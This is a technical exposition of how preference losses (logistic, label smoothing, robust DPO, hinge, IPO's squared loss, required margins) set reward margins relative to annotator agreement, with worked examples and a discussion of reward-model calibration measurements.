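A dataset is linearly separable if some choice of weights gives the chosen response a higher score than the rejected one on every pair. Multiplying those weights by any number greater than 1 then increases every margin and lowers the loss on every pair. A large model can easily separate data with one label per pair. If the feature differences are linearly independent, some choice of weights produces any given set of margins, including one that matches random labels. Separation is impossible if two annotators disagreed about the same pair, because the margin for that pair cannot be both positive and negative.

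In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove that when gradient descent minimizes the logistic loss on separable data, the loss goes to zero while the weights and all the training margins go to infinity. The proof takes the inner product of the gradient with weights that separate the data. Every pair contributes a negative number to this product, so the gradient can't be zero at any finite point, and gradient descent can't converge to finite weights.

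Their main theorem describes how the weights grow. After t steps the weights are approximately

w(t) = ŵ log t + a correction,

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training pair a margin of at least 1. For almost all datasets the correction stays bounded. The pairs with the smallest margins determine ŵ, because each pair's pull on the weights shrinks like exp(−margin), so eventually only the hardest pairs matter. Leaving the correction aside, the hardest pairs have a margin of about 6.9 after 1,000 steps. A pair that ŵ separates three times as widely has a margin of about 21. Neither number has anything to do with the share of people who would agree with the label.

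Soudry and colleagues also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. Between epoch 50 and epoch 4,000, the length of the last layer's weight vector doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. The validation error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the validation loss more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, because the network assigned more extreme probabilities, which increased the loss on the remaining mistakes. In the linear case, they prove that the validation loss grows at least as fast as log t if ŵ misclassifies even one validation example.

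They advise developers to decide when to stop training by looking at the error rate instead of the validation loss. That makes sense for a classifier that only has to pick the right label, but it is poor advice for a reward model whose margins will go into exp(reward/β), because its ranking accuracy can keep improving while its margins grow far past what human agreement rates imply. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. Order is enough if the developer samples several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, but two reward models with the same ranking can lead to very different tilted policies.

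The theorem covers linear models and plain gradient descent, and Soudry and colleagues extend it to a single layer of a deeper network under restrictive conditions. A deep network can also increase margins by lengthening its hidden-state vectors. In their experiments, Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients, converged to a different direction. But the lack of a finite minimum is a property of the loss and the data, so it doesn't depend on the optimizer. Stopping early limits the margins. By the logarithmic rule, 100 steps produce half the margin of 10,000.

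### How easy pairs widen the gaps among good responses

A reward model computes all its scores from the same weights, so if training scales up the weights to separate good responses from bad ones, it scales up every other difference too, including those among good responses. These larger differences narrow the choice among good responses, which a large margin between good and bad would not do by itself.

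Suppose a reward model has one parameter, θ, and gives each response a reward of θ × quality. Response A has a quality of 1.0, response B has 0.9, and a third, bad response has 0. The dataset compares A and B with the bad response equally often, but never with each other. Annotators always reject the bad response.

| θ | Average loss | Implied share preferring A to B | Policy odds of A to B at β = 0.5 |
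|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 52.5% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.009 | 62% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.00008 | 73% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.00000001 | 88% | 55 to 1 |

Going from θ = 5 to θ = 20 lowers the loss by less than 0.01, which a developer watching a training curve might not notice. If A and B are equally likely under the reference policy, the same change takes the optimal policy from choosing A 2.7 times as often as B to choosing it 55 times as often, though the dataset contains no information about which of them people prefer.

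Labels comparing A with B would stop θ from growing without limit. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A. The margin between the two is 0.1θ, so the loss on these labels alone is lowest at θ = log(1.5)/0.1, or about 4.1. Raising θ from 5 to 20 would add 0.25 to the loss on this pair, far more than the 0.009 reduction on the easy pairs. If a tenth of all comparisons are between A and B, the total loss is lowest at θ = 7.4, where the model implies that 68% prefer A. If half of them are, it is lowest at 5.8, which implies 64%. Both values are above 4.1 because the loss on the easy pairs still falls as θ grows.

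Developers often remove the comparisons that would restrain the margins. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that Meta's Llama 3 team discarded pairs with similar responses before DPO training. Alibaba's Qwen2 team sampled several responses and kept only those a reward model scored highest and lowest.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of this practice on a translation model. They sampled 32 English translations of each Chinese sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They then trained with DPO on either the clear pairs alone or both kinds of pairs, and computed reward margins on held-out sentences.

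When the model was trained only on clear pairs with β = 1, the margins on tied pairs averaged 0.4 but had a standard deviation of 7.9. A margin of 7.9 implies that more than 99.9% of people prefer one of two translations, even though BLEURT gave them nearly equal scores. Most of the implied probabilities on tied pairs were close to 0 or 1. After the researchers added tied pairs to the training data, the standard deviation on tied pairs fell to 2.7, and the average margin on clear pairs fell from 10.0 to 2.5. The model also stayed closer to the reference policy.

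This matches the one-parameter example's prediction, except that the large margins on tied pairs went in both directions. Training seems to have amplified any small difference the model could detect between two translations, whether or not it mattered. But an automatic metric supplied the labels, so the experiment doesn't show how margins compare with human agreement. Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO also lowered the translations' BLEURT scores, which explains why developers leave such pairs out.

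### Margins along chains of comparisons

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so margins add:

r_A − r_C = (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C).

If 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, each margin is log 9, and the margin between A and C is their sum, log 81, or 4.39. The model implies that 98.8% of people prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared them. Adding margins multiplies the odds, so four comparisons in a chain, each with 75% agreement, also give odds of 81 to 1.

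If people choose as the model assumes, 98.8% is correct, but the assumption is a strong one. Sun and colleagues point out that the sum of two independent logistic variables isn't logistic, so the differences between annotators' biases can't be independent from one pair to the next. The model is consistent if each annotator's bias toward each response independently follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell-shaped curve, with the same scale. The Thurstone model, which uses Gaussian biases, also adds margins, and it gives 99.5% for two 90% steps.

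Suppose instead that 90% of people prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 90% prefer A to C. No set of scores fits all three rates. With equal numbers of labels on each pair, the logistic loss is lowest when the model predicts 84% for each of the first two comparisons and 96% for A over C. Including the direct comparison between A and C lowers that last prediction from the 98.8% implied by the other two rates alone, but the model still overstates how many people prefer A to C.

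A chain of comparisons can also run through a bad response, in which case a few stray votes can change the margin a lot. Suppose 100 people compare A with gibberish and another 100 compare B with the same gibberish. One person in the first group prefers the gibberish, perhaps by clicking the wrong button, and three in the second group do. The fitted margins are log 99 and log(97/3), or 4.60 and 3.48. The difference gives A a margin of 1.12 over B, which implies that 75% of people prefer A. At β = 0.5, the policy's odds of A to B would be more than 9 to 1 because of two extra votes out of 200, even though none of the 200 people compared A with B.

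### Direct preference optimization and unanimous labels

DPO applies the same logistic loss, but the margin between the chosen response w and the rejected response l is β times the change in the policy's log odds:

m = β × [log(π(w)/π(l)) − log(π_ref(w)/π_ref(l))].

If people split 80 to 20 in favour of w over l, and the dataset reflects this, the loss is lowest at m = log 4, and the policy's log odds of w over l shift from the reference by (log 4)/β. A larger β then keeps the policy closer to the reference. But if every label favours w, the loss keeps falling as m grows. As m goes to infinity, so does the shift in log odds, and the probability of l relative to w goes to zero for any finite β.

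This is Azar and colleagues' central criticism of DPO (they write τ for β). They argue that the KL penalty gets weaker as preferences become more deterministic, until it has no effect on a unanimous pair. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes the same problem in terms of the implicit reward, which has no upper bound and can dominate the KL term. Azar and colleagues propose replacing the logistic loss with a squared loss that has a finite target.

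One experiment tested the argument on a policy that chooses among three actions, a, b and c, starting from a uniform reference. The dataset had one label for each pair: a beat b, b beat c, and a beat c. Training ran for 18,000 steps with Adam, and every run was repeated with ten random seeds. DPO ended up always choosing a, for every value of β tested. The theory predicts this because the dataset violates Ford's condition, since a never loses. If c had beaten a instead, the three labels would have formed a loop, and DPO's best policy would have been the reference.

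In a second experiment, people disagreed about a and b, and c had no wins. Azar and colleagues report that DPO reduced the probability of c to zero at every β. (The printed dataset contains only the two labels on a and b, which would leave c out of DPO's loss, so the actual dataset presumably included a comparison that c lost.) They consider this the more common problem in practice, because when a small dataset is drawn from a very large set of responses, many responses appear once and lose.

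β matters more in finite training than the limit at infinite training time suggests. Suppose a policy has two responses and one label, and gradient descent adjusts the log odds directly, with a step size of 0.01 for a million steps. At β = 1 the odds change by a factor of about 10,000, but at β = 10 they change by a factor of only 4. The margin is still larger at β = 10 because it is ten times the change in log odds. Both runs would eventually reach a deterministic policy, but the second would take impractically long. Azar and colleagues also accept that early stopping can limit the overfitting.

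The severity of the problem depends on whether people actually agree or the dataset has too few labels to show their disagreement. If everybody prefers a poem to gibberish, a policy that never produces gibberish does no harm. But if 80% of people prefer one poem to another and the dataset's only label for the pair favors the first, DPO's optimum never produces the second, which a fifth of people would have chosen.

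Training a separate reward model may offer some protection against inflated margins, since it produces finite rewards and the developer can then choose β. Azar and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF may be more robust in practice because regularization keeps the reward model from fully fitting unanimous labels, for which the best rewards are infinite. They prove that standard RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy whenever a finite reward minimizes the logistic loss. If their explanation is right, a developer who trained the reward model longer, or with less regularization, would lose some of this protection.

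## What label smoothing, noise models and margin caps do to the fitted margin

The calculation that gave log(p/(1 − p)) for the logistic loss also works for other losses. If a share p of annotators prefer response A, the fitted margin is the one that minimizes the average loss over annotators. For the logistic loss, this margin is 1.10 at 75% agreement and 2.20 at 90%, and no finite margin minimizes the loss at 100%. The 100% case also applies to a contested pair if the model memorizes a single label for it, because that label is then fitted as if annotators were unanimous.

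Developers have changed the logistic loss in several ways. Some of the changes keep every margin finite, and others make margins larger than before.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing trains the reward model toward a preference probability of 1 − ε instead of 1. Each label in favour of A contributes

loss = (1 − ε) log(1 + exp(−m)) + ε log(1 + exp(m)),

which is the logistic loss for that label with a weight of 1 − ε, plus the loss for the opposite label with a weight of ε. The DPO code in PyTorch's torchtune library contains exactly these two terms. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, call this the conservative loss, after a 2023 proposal to use it in DPO.

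When a share p of annotators choose A, the total weight on A's side is

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

With label smoothing ε, the slope of the average loss is σ(m) − q, where m is the margin and q is the agreement rate after smoothing. The loss is therefore lowest at m = log(q/(1 − q)). With ε = 0.1, agreement rates of 75%, 90% and 100% become 70%, 82% and 90%, which give fitted margins of 0.85, 1.52 and 2.20. The largest possible fitted margin is log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 4.60 for ε = 0.01 and 1.39 for ε = 0.2.

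Label smoothing also reduces margins that are already too large. On a unanimous pair with a margin of 4.60, the logistic loss has a slope of −0.01, so the margin keeps growing. With ε = 0.1 the slope is +0.09, so training lowers the margin.

Label smoothing can also restrain the margins among good responses. In the earlier one-parameter example, the logistic loss let the reward scale θ grow without limit, and the margin between the two good responses, A and B, grew with it even though nobody had compared them. With ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest at θ = 2.31, which puts A ahead of B by 0.23 and implies that 56% of people prefer A. At β = 0.5, the policy's odds of A to B then rise by a factor of 1.6, compared with 55 at θ = 20.

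Label smoothing is crude because it applies the same ε to every pair. With ε = 0.1, a pair with thousands of labels, 90% of which agree, gets a margin of 1.52 when the right margin is 2.20. A pair with one label and a true agreement rate of 60% should have a margin of 0.41, but a model that memorizes the label still gives it 2.20. Raising ε to 0.4 would correct that pair, but it would also limit the margin between a poem and gibberish to 0.41.

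### Modelling annotators' mistakes

Christiano and colleagues changed the model's prediction instead of the labels. They assumed that annotators answer uniformly at random 10% of the time, so the predicted chance that an annotator chooses A is

0.9σ(m) + 0.05.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, even when one option is far better than the other. The predicted probability that a person prefers the better option therefore stays between 5% and 95%. If a fraction p of labels favor one option, the fitted margin is log((p − 0.05)/(0.95 − p)), which is 1.25 at 75% agreement and 2.83 at 90%. At 95% and above, no finite margin minimizes the loss.

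All these margins are larger than the logistic ones because the assumption attributes part of the observed dissent to error. The assumption also protects against mistaken labels. Suppose the model has a margin of 4.60 in favour of A and somebody clicks B by accident. The slope for that label is 0.99 under the logistic loss, close to its maximum, but 0.15 under the 10% assumption, so the mistake has about a sixth of the effect.

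However, the 10% assumption removes a limit on the fitted margins. In the earlier example, a few stray votes for gibberish gave poem A a spurious margin of 1.12 over poem B. Treating those votes as errors removes that margin, but it makes both poems' margins over the gibberish infinite, and the data no longer determine the gap between the poems.

Christiano and colleagues also penalized large weights in the reward model and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. They let annotators declare a tie, which entered the data as half a vote for each clip. The loss on a tie is lowest at a margin of zero, so ties discourage scaling up all the rewards.

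Ray Chowdhury and colleagues study a general version, in which a share ε of labels flip after people have made their choices. A random answer is wrong half the time, so the 2017 assumption corresponds to ε = 0.05. The exact loss under this noise model is

−log((1 − ε)σ(m) + εσ(−m)).

The conservative loss is an upper bound on the exact noise model's loss. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the logarithms, so moving the logarithm inside the sum can only increase the loss. But the two losses are minimized at different margins. At 75% agreement and ε = 0.1, the exact noise model raises the fitted margin from the logistic value of 1.10 to 1.47, while the conservative loss lowers it to 0.85.

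They reject both losses as biased and propose another, robust DPO:

[(1 − ε) log(1 + exp(−m)) − ε log(1 + exp(m))] / (1 − 2ε).

The minus sign subtracts the expected effect of flipped labels, so the average over random flips equals the logistic loss on clean labels. When a share p of the observed labels favour A, the slope is σ(m) − (p − ε)/(1 − 2ε), and the best margin is

log((p − ε)/(1 − p − ε)).

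With ε = 0.1, the margin is again 1.47 at 75% agreement. At 90% the denominator is zero and the margin is infinite, because the assumed errors account for every dissenting label.

At 100% agreement, the debiased loss increases the margin much faster than the logistic loss does. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the debiased loss's gradient weight exceeds that of ordinary DPO by ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 for ε = 0.1. This excess stays constant as the margin grows, so the loss on a unanimous pair falls without limit. If gradient descent adjusts only that margin with a step size of 1, the margin reaches about 127 after 1,000 steps, compared with 6.9 for the logistic loss.

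Ray Chowdhury and colleagues regard the stronger pull as an advantage, since more than half of the labels are correct and the policy learns faster on average. Their guarantees assume that the policy's parameters and scores stay within fixed limits. Under that assumption, and with enough data for the flips to average out, the debiased loss recovers the clean margins. In a large network that memorizes one label per pair, the flips don't average out, and the loss doesn't enforce the limits. Even in theory, the method needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as it would with clean data, or 1.6 times as many at ε = 0.1 and 25 times as many at ε = 0.4.

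Developers could easily confuse the two methods because, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the argument `label_smoothing`, a number between 0 and 0.5, sets ε for both the conservative loss and the robust one. A value of 0.1 reduces the margin on a 75% pair to 0.85 with the conservative loss and raises it to 1.47 with the robust loss.

### Is a dissenting label a mistake?

The labels on a single pair aren't enough to determine which correction is right. If 75% of them favour A, they are consistent with any of the following.

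| Assumed flip rate | Agreement without errors | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75% | 1.10 |
| 5% | 77.8% | 1.25 |
| 10% | 81.3% | 1.47 |
| 20% | 91.7% | 2.40 |
| 25% | 100% | infinite |

If a quarter of people really prefer B, as at the top of the table, the policy should still produce B. If every vote for B was a mistake, as at the bottom, the policy should never produce it.

Much of the literature on robust training favours the second reading. *RE-PO* attributes label noise to annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, varying expertise and low-effort or adversarial feedback. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) treats the Bradley-Terry model as a description of people's true intentions, which distraction or tampering then corrupts. *ROPO* (2024) counts both incorrect and ambiguous preferences as noise and cites studies that found noise levels of 20% to 40%.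 But an ambiguous pair may be one on which tastes differ. If a developer assumed a flip rate of 30%, a pair with 60% observed agreement would be treated as having 75% true agreement, and the margin would rise from 0.41 to 1.10. At β = 0.1, the factor by which the margin multiplies the policy's odds would rise from 58 to about 59,000.

Xu and colleagues let the flip rate vary from pair to pair. A small model predicts it from the responses' length, perplexity (how improbable they are under the language model) and reward margin. At a predicted flip rate of 50%, the pair has no effect on training, and above 50%, training can push toward the rejected response. This is more realistic than a constant rate, since people probably mislabel long or difficult texts more often. But the predicted flip rate depends partly on the margins that the policy implies, so an inflated margin could cause the method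 to treat a minority's labels as errors.

Other researchers treat disagreement as information. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, model mislabelling and uncertainty as separate sources of noise. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that preferences vary across people and that a label should be a probability p, such as 70%, estimated from several annotators or an AI judge. If p replaces 1 − ε in the conservative loss, the best margin is log(p/(1 − p)). This is the logistic value, without the infinite margins that single labels cause. For a 50:50 label the best margin is zero, so the policy keeps the reference's odds between the two responses.

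*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* nonetheless objects to matching people's preferences this closely. In a small simulation with 100 possible actions, the training data had a peak among low-reward actions, and the policy from the conservative loss was most likely to choose an action near that peak. A developer who always takes the model's most probable output would then get a poor one. The alternative it proposes multiplies the margin by 2p − 1 inside the logistic loss:

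loss = log(1 + exp(−(2p − 1)m)).

Under this loss, evenly split pairs have no effect on training, and contested pairs have a weak effect at first. For any agreement p above 50%, the loss always falls as the margin m grows. The optimal margin is therefore infinite even at 60% agreement, and disagreement affects only how fast the margin grows. Contested pairs can also overtake unanimous ones. If gradient descent adjusts each margin separately with a step size of 1, a pair with 75% agreement has a margin of 11.0 after 1,000 steps, while a unanimous pair has a margin of 6.9.

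Developers could learn more about the error rate by collecting extra labels. Labels on pairs where nobody could reasonably disagree, such as a poem and gibberish, would show how often people make mistakes. For contested pairs, developers could ask the same person twice, because someone with a stable preference should give the same answer both times, while a mistake usually wouldn't be repeated.

### Required margins

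Meta's *Llama 2* report contains a change that looks like a cap and has the opposite effect. Annotators rated each preference as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. *Llama 2* (2023) turned the rating into a required margin M and subtracted it inside the logistic loss:

loss = log(1 + exp(−(m − M))).

The report tested M values of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four ratings, and a larger set of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The stated aim was to separate scores more when the responses differed more.

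With a required margin M, a chosen response has to lead by M before its loss falls to 0.69, the ordinary logistic loss at a tie. If every label on a pair carries the same M, setting the slope of the average loss to zero gives a quadratic equation in exp(m), where m is the fitted margin. For M = 1, the best margin is 1.78 at 75% agreement and 3.10 at 90%, which is 0.68 and 0.90 more than the logistic values. The increase approaches M as agreement rises. It is smaller on contested pairs because dissenting labels also require a margin of M, in the other direction. For M = 3, the margins at the same agreement rates are 3.70 and 5.08, which imply 97.6% and 99.4% agreement.

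Unanimous pairs still have no finite optimum, so their margins keep growing. After 100 steps of size 1, a unanimous pair has a margin of about 7.5 with M = 3, compared with 4.6 without M.

The strength of one annotator's preference also isn't the same as the share of people who hold it, though the two go together. *Llama 2* reports that people agree more often on pairs with distinct responses, and its helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotator on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs and 54.7% of the "negligibly better" ones. The ordinary logistic loss already produces larger margins where agreement is higher, so the required margin counts the difference twice. If a reward model agrees with annotators on 80.7% of a group of pairs, its implied probabilities should average about 81%, which corresponds to a margin of roughly 1.4, while a margin of 3 implies 95%.

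The margin term may still suit a developer who only wants a better ranking. *Llama 2* found that it improved accuracy, especially on clearly different responses, though it also pushed scores toward two extremes. Meta dropped the term from its next generation of models because the improvements diminished as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of responses rated 5 and 2 out of 5, which would require a margin of 3, and adds that using the strength of preferences hasn't become standard practice.

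### Hinge and squared losses

The hinge loss also has a required margin, but it stops pushing a pair's margin up once the pair reaches it. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues write the loss, in units of reward, as max(0, 1 − m). If a fraction p of labels favor A, the average loss for margins between −1 and 1 is p(1 − m) + (1 − p)(1 + m), which has a slope of 1 − 2p. Any majority for A makes this slope negative, so the margin rises to 1. Beyond 1, labels favoring A have no effect, and labels favoring B push the margin back down.

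The margin that minimizes the hinge loss is therefore 1 whether 51% of people prefer A or 99% do. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 1 implies 73% agreement, so the hinge loss overstates the margin for narrower majorities and understates it for wider ones. For a 51:49 split, the correct margin is 0.04, and the hinge loss makes it 25 times too large. Preferences between two good poems are often this close, so the hinge loss can inflate their margin.

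When all annotators agree on a pair, no opposing labels reduce the margin, and the loss is zero at any margin of 1 or more. The pair stops contributing to training once its margin reaches 1, but if the weights grow to separate a harder pair, the margins on easy pairs grow too.

The squared loss that Azar and colleagues propose for training the policy directly, a method they call IPO, has a target of 1/2 in units of reward. The average loss is

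p(m − 1/2)² + (1 − p)(m + 1/2)²,

which is lowest at m = (2p − 1)/2. This gives 0.25 at 75% agreement, 0.40 at 90% and 0.50 at 100%. The margin rises in a straight line with agreement, so going from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009, where the logistic loss would add 2.31. A margin above the target also raises the loss, so unlike the hinge loss, the squared loss pulls back on unanimous pairs.

Azar and colleagues replace the Bradley-Terry score as the reward with the probability that a response beats a random draw from the comparison set. In their simplest example, there are two responses, everybody prefers the first, and the reference policy is uniform. The random draw matches the response being scored half the time, and such a tie counts as half a win, so the first response wins with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4. The gap is 1/2, so the optimal policy gives the first response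 probability σ(0.5/β), which is 62% at β = 1, whereas DPO gives it 100% at every β.

In the three-response dataset where a beat b, b beat c and a beat c, the same calculation gives win probabilities of 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. The margin between a and c is 2/3, above the target of 1/2, because it must equal the sum of the a-b and b-c margins. At β = 1 the optimal policy gives a, b and c probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%. In the paper's training runs with large β, DPO converged to a single answer and IPO did not.

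The last example from Azar and colleagues has four responses and preferences that no set of scores can reproduce. The fourth response beats each of the others 75% of the time. The first beats the second 99% of the time but loses to the third and fourth 75% of the time. They report that at β = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO favoured the first, and they blame the 99% preference for distorting DPO's choice. That explanation is doubtful because, when annotators compare every pair equally often, the logistic loss ranks responses by their total wins, and its exact minimum puts the fourth response 0.85 ahead of the first. DPO's choice in the experiment must have come from something else, perhaps uneven sampling or unfinished training.

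### Penalties and priors on reward size

A developer can also keep the logistic loss and add a penalty for large rewards. With a penalty of 0.05m² on a pair's margin m, the slope of the total loss is σ(m) − p + 0.1m. Setting the slope to zero gives margins of 0.74 at 75% agreement, 1.24 at 90% and 1.63 at 100%. The penalty grows with the square of the margin, while the gain from a larger margin on a unanimous pair shrinks toward zero, so the fitted margin is always finite.

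The penalty usually applies to the network's weights. For a linear reward model with weights w and penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², setting w = 0 makes every margin zero, so the average loss is log 2 and the penalty is zero. The loss plus penalty at the best weights can't exceed this total, so the penalty is at most log 2 and ‖w‖ is at most √(2 log 2/λ), or 11.8 for λ = 0.01. The margin on any pair, including pairs that nobody compared, is therefore at most this bound times the distance between the pair's features. However, the limit is loose, and it is unrelated to agreement rates unless the developer tunes λ on held-out labels.

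The Bayesian estimate with a uniform prior amounts to adding one imaginary vote for each side. If 20 people judge a pair, 75% agreement becomes 16 votes to 6, and the margin is 0.98. At 90% agreement the margin is 1.85, and at 100% it is log 21, or 3.04. Real votes outweigh the imaginary ones as they accumulate, so 1,000 unanimous votes give a margin of 6.91. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 would give that pair a margin of 2.20, the same as it gives a pair with a single vote.

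### The margins compared

The table gives the margin that minimizes each average loss. It includes 60% agreement because pairs of acceptable responses often have agreement rates near that.

| Loss | 60% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.41 | 1.10 | 2.20 | infinite |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 1.52 | 2.20 |
| Random answers 10% of the time | 0.45 | 1.25 | 2.83 | infinite |
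| Debiased (robust DPO), ε = 0.1 | 0.51 | 1.47 | infinite | infinite, loss unbounded below |
| Geometric averaging of soft labels | infinite | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Logistic, required margin of 1 | 0.73 | 1.78 | 3.10 | infinite |
| Logistic, required margin of 3 | 2.32 | 3.70 | 5.08 | infinite |
| Hinge, cap of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |
| Squared, ceiling of 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
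| Logistic with a penalty of 0.05m² | 0.29 | 0.74 | 1.24 | 1.63 |
| Logistic with one added vote per side, 20 labels | 0.37 | 0.98 | 1.85 | 3.04 |

Only label smoothing, the squared loss, the penalty and the added votes give a margin that is finite in every column and still increases with agreement. The change that keeps the margin finite on memorized pairs also makes each of these methods understate the Bradley-Terry margin when labels are plentiful. The understatement is smallest for the added votes, because their influence fades as labels accumulate.

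### What a cap leaves to β

How much a cap on the margin limits the policy depends on β. Among N equally likely acceptable responses whose rewards span a range R, the reward-range bound guarantees an entropy of at least log N − R/β. Entropy is never negative, so the bound is uninformative once β falls below R/log N. With 100 acceptable responses and a range of 2.20, this threshold is β = 0.48. Under the squared loss, rewards are win probabilities, so R is below 1 and the bound stays positive for β down to about 0.22.

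Below that point, a policy can put nearly all its probability on one response. Suppose everybody prefers the same one of 100 responses to each of the others, and the others tie with each other. The squared loss gives the favourite a margin of 0.5 over each of them. With a uniform reference, the favourite's probability is 1.6% at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.1 and 99.6% at β = 0.05. The margin is the same in all three cases, so the increase comes from lowering β.

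Limiting the margin of each pair also doesn't limit R, because margins add along chains of comparisons. With ε = 0.1, one annotator's full ranking of three responses produces a margin of 1.63 between neighbours and 3.27 between the best and the worst, which exceeds the pairwise maximum of 2.20. If annotators compare only neighbours in a ranking of nine, the range is eight times 2.20, or 17.6. Bounding the scores themselves after fitting the reward model avoids this problem but doesn't remove the dependence on β.

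Changing the loss has some of the same effect as changing β. Near an even split, label smoothing multiplies the logistic margin by about 1 − 2ε, the debiased loss divides it by the same amount, and the squared loss divides it by about 4. For such pairs, the squared loss at β = 0.1 leads to roughly the same policy as the logistic loss at β = 0.4. Hugging Face's DPO trainer offers the logistic, hinge and squared losses, with the logistic loss as the default. A developer who switches between them without changing β also changes the effective strength of the KL penalty. If the squared loss then gives more varied outputs, the developer can't tell whether this is due to its ceiling on the margins of near-unanimous pairs or whether a larger β would have done the same. To separate the two effects, the developer has to tune β for each loss, for example until the policies have the same KL divergence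 from the reference.

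## Are trained reward models overconfident? Calibration measurements

For every pair of responses, a reward model implies a probability, σ(m), that people prefer the first. If the model is well calibrated, about 75% of the labels should favour the first response on pairs where the implied probability is 75%. Published tests disagree about whether reward models are well calibrated, partly because they compare the probabilities with different things.

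### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts pairs into bins by the probability the model implies for the response it scores higher, then takes the absolute difference in each bin between the average implied probability and the share of labels that agree with the model. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that the true preference probabilities are unknown, so observed shares are used instead.

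Suppose two reward models each score 100 pairs, with one label per pair.

| Pairs in bin | Average implied probability | Labels agreeing with model 1 | Labels agreeing with model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60% | 55% | 65% |
| 40 | 75% | 65% | 85% |
| 20 | 90% | 80% | 100% |

Model 1 has an ECE of 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 0.08. Model 2 also has an ECE of 0.08, but model 1 is overconfident in every bin and model 2 is underconfident in every bin. A researcher has to keep the sign of each gap to tell them apart. Both models have an average implied probability of 72%, but model 1's accuracy is 64% and model 2's is 80%.

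Accuracy doesn't depend on the scale of the margins, because it only measures how often the chosen response has the higher score. Tripling all of model 1's rewards would leave its accuracy at 64%, but would raise its implied probabilities to about 77%, 96% and 99.9%, and its ECE to about 0.25.

ECE can also be low when individual margins are wrong. If half the pairs are unanimous and half are evenly split, a model that predicts a 75% preference for every pair has an ECE of zero, though it gives the evenly split pairs a margin of 1.10 instead of 0. ECE is also insensitive to margin inflation on near-unanimous comparisons. If 99% of people agree and the model predicts 99.9%, the error adds at most 0.009 to the ECE, but the extra margin of 2.31 multiplies the optimal policy's odds by 10 at β = 1 and by 100 at β = 0.5.

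### Reward models on RewardBench 2

*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs et al., ICML 2026) tested the Bradley-Terry reward models listed on the *RewardBench 2* (2025) leaderboard. For most prompts in this benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Thies and colleagues turn four scores into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items. The probability that a response is the best of the four is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the four exponentials. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. The optimal policy at β = 1 has the same probabilities if the four responses are equally likely under the reference policy.

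The formula in the paper's appendix divides each raw score by the sum of the raw scores. That would be a mistake for Bradley-Terry rewards, because they can be negative and only their differences matter, so the researchers presumably exponentiated the scores first.

They excluded two models trained with quantile regression because their scores can't be interpreted this way. They then pooled the probabilities for all four positions, sorted them into ten bins of equal width and computed the ECE. Pooling makes overconfidence look smaller. Suppose that on each of 100 prompts a model assigns 97% to its top-scored response and 1% to each of the other three, and the top-scored response is correct on 70 prompts. The error for the top-scored responses alone is 0.27. Of the 300 other responses, 30 are correct, which is 10% rather than the predicted 1%. The pooled ECE is 0.25 × 0.27 + 0.75 × 0.09, or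 0.135. As a rough guide for pairwise rankings, the appendix gives an ECE above 0.1 as clearly uncalibrated.

Among the ten best-calibrated models, low calibration error tended to go with high accuracy. The ranking of models by ECE correlated most strongly, though imperfectly, with the overall leaderboard score. Among individual categories, it correlated most with Safety and Focus, which tests whether a response addresses the question, and least with Math and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that Safety and Focus responses can be partly right, so confidence can track quality, whereas one small error can ruin a mathematical answer.

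Thies and colleagues don't report whether the reward models were overconfident or underconfident, but the correlation between accuracy and good calibration is weak evidence of overconfidence. If several models all give their favourite about 95%, the more accurate ones have smaller calibration errors. If they all give it only 40%, greater accuracy means larger errors once accuracy exceeds 40%. The evidence is weak because more accurate models may also differ in how confident they are.

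The benchmark's labels record which response is correct rather than which one annotators prefer, so a reward model that accurately predicted that 80% of annotators would choose the correct answer could look underconfident.

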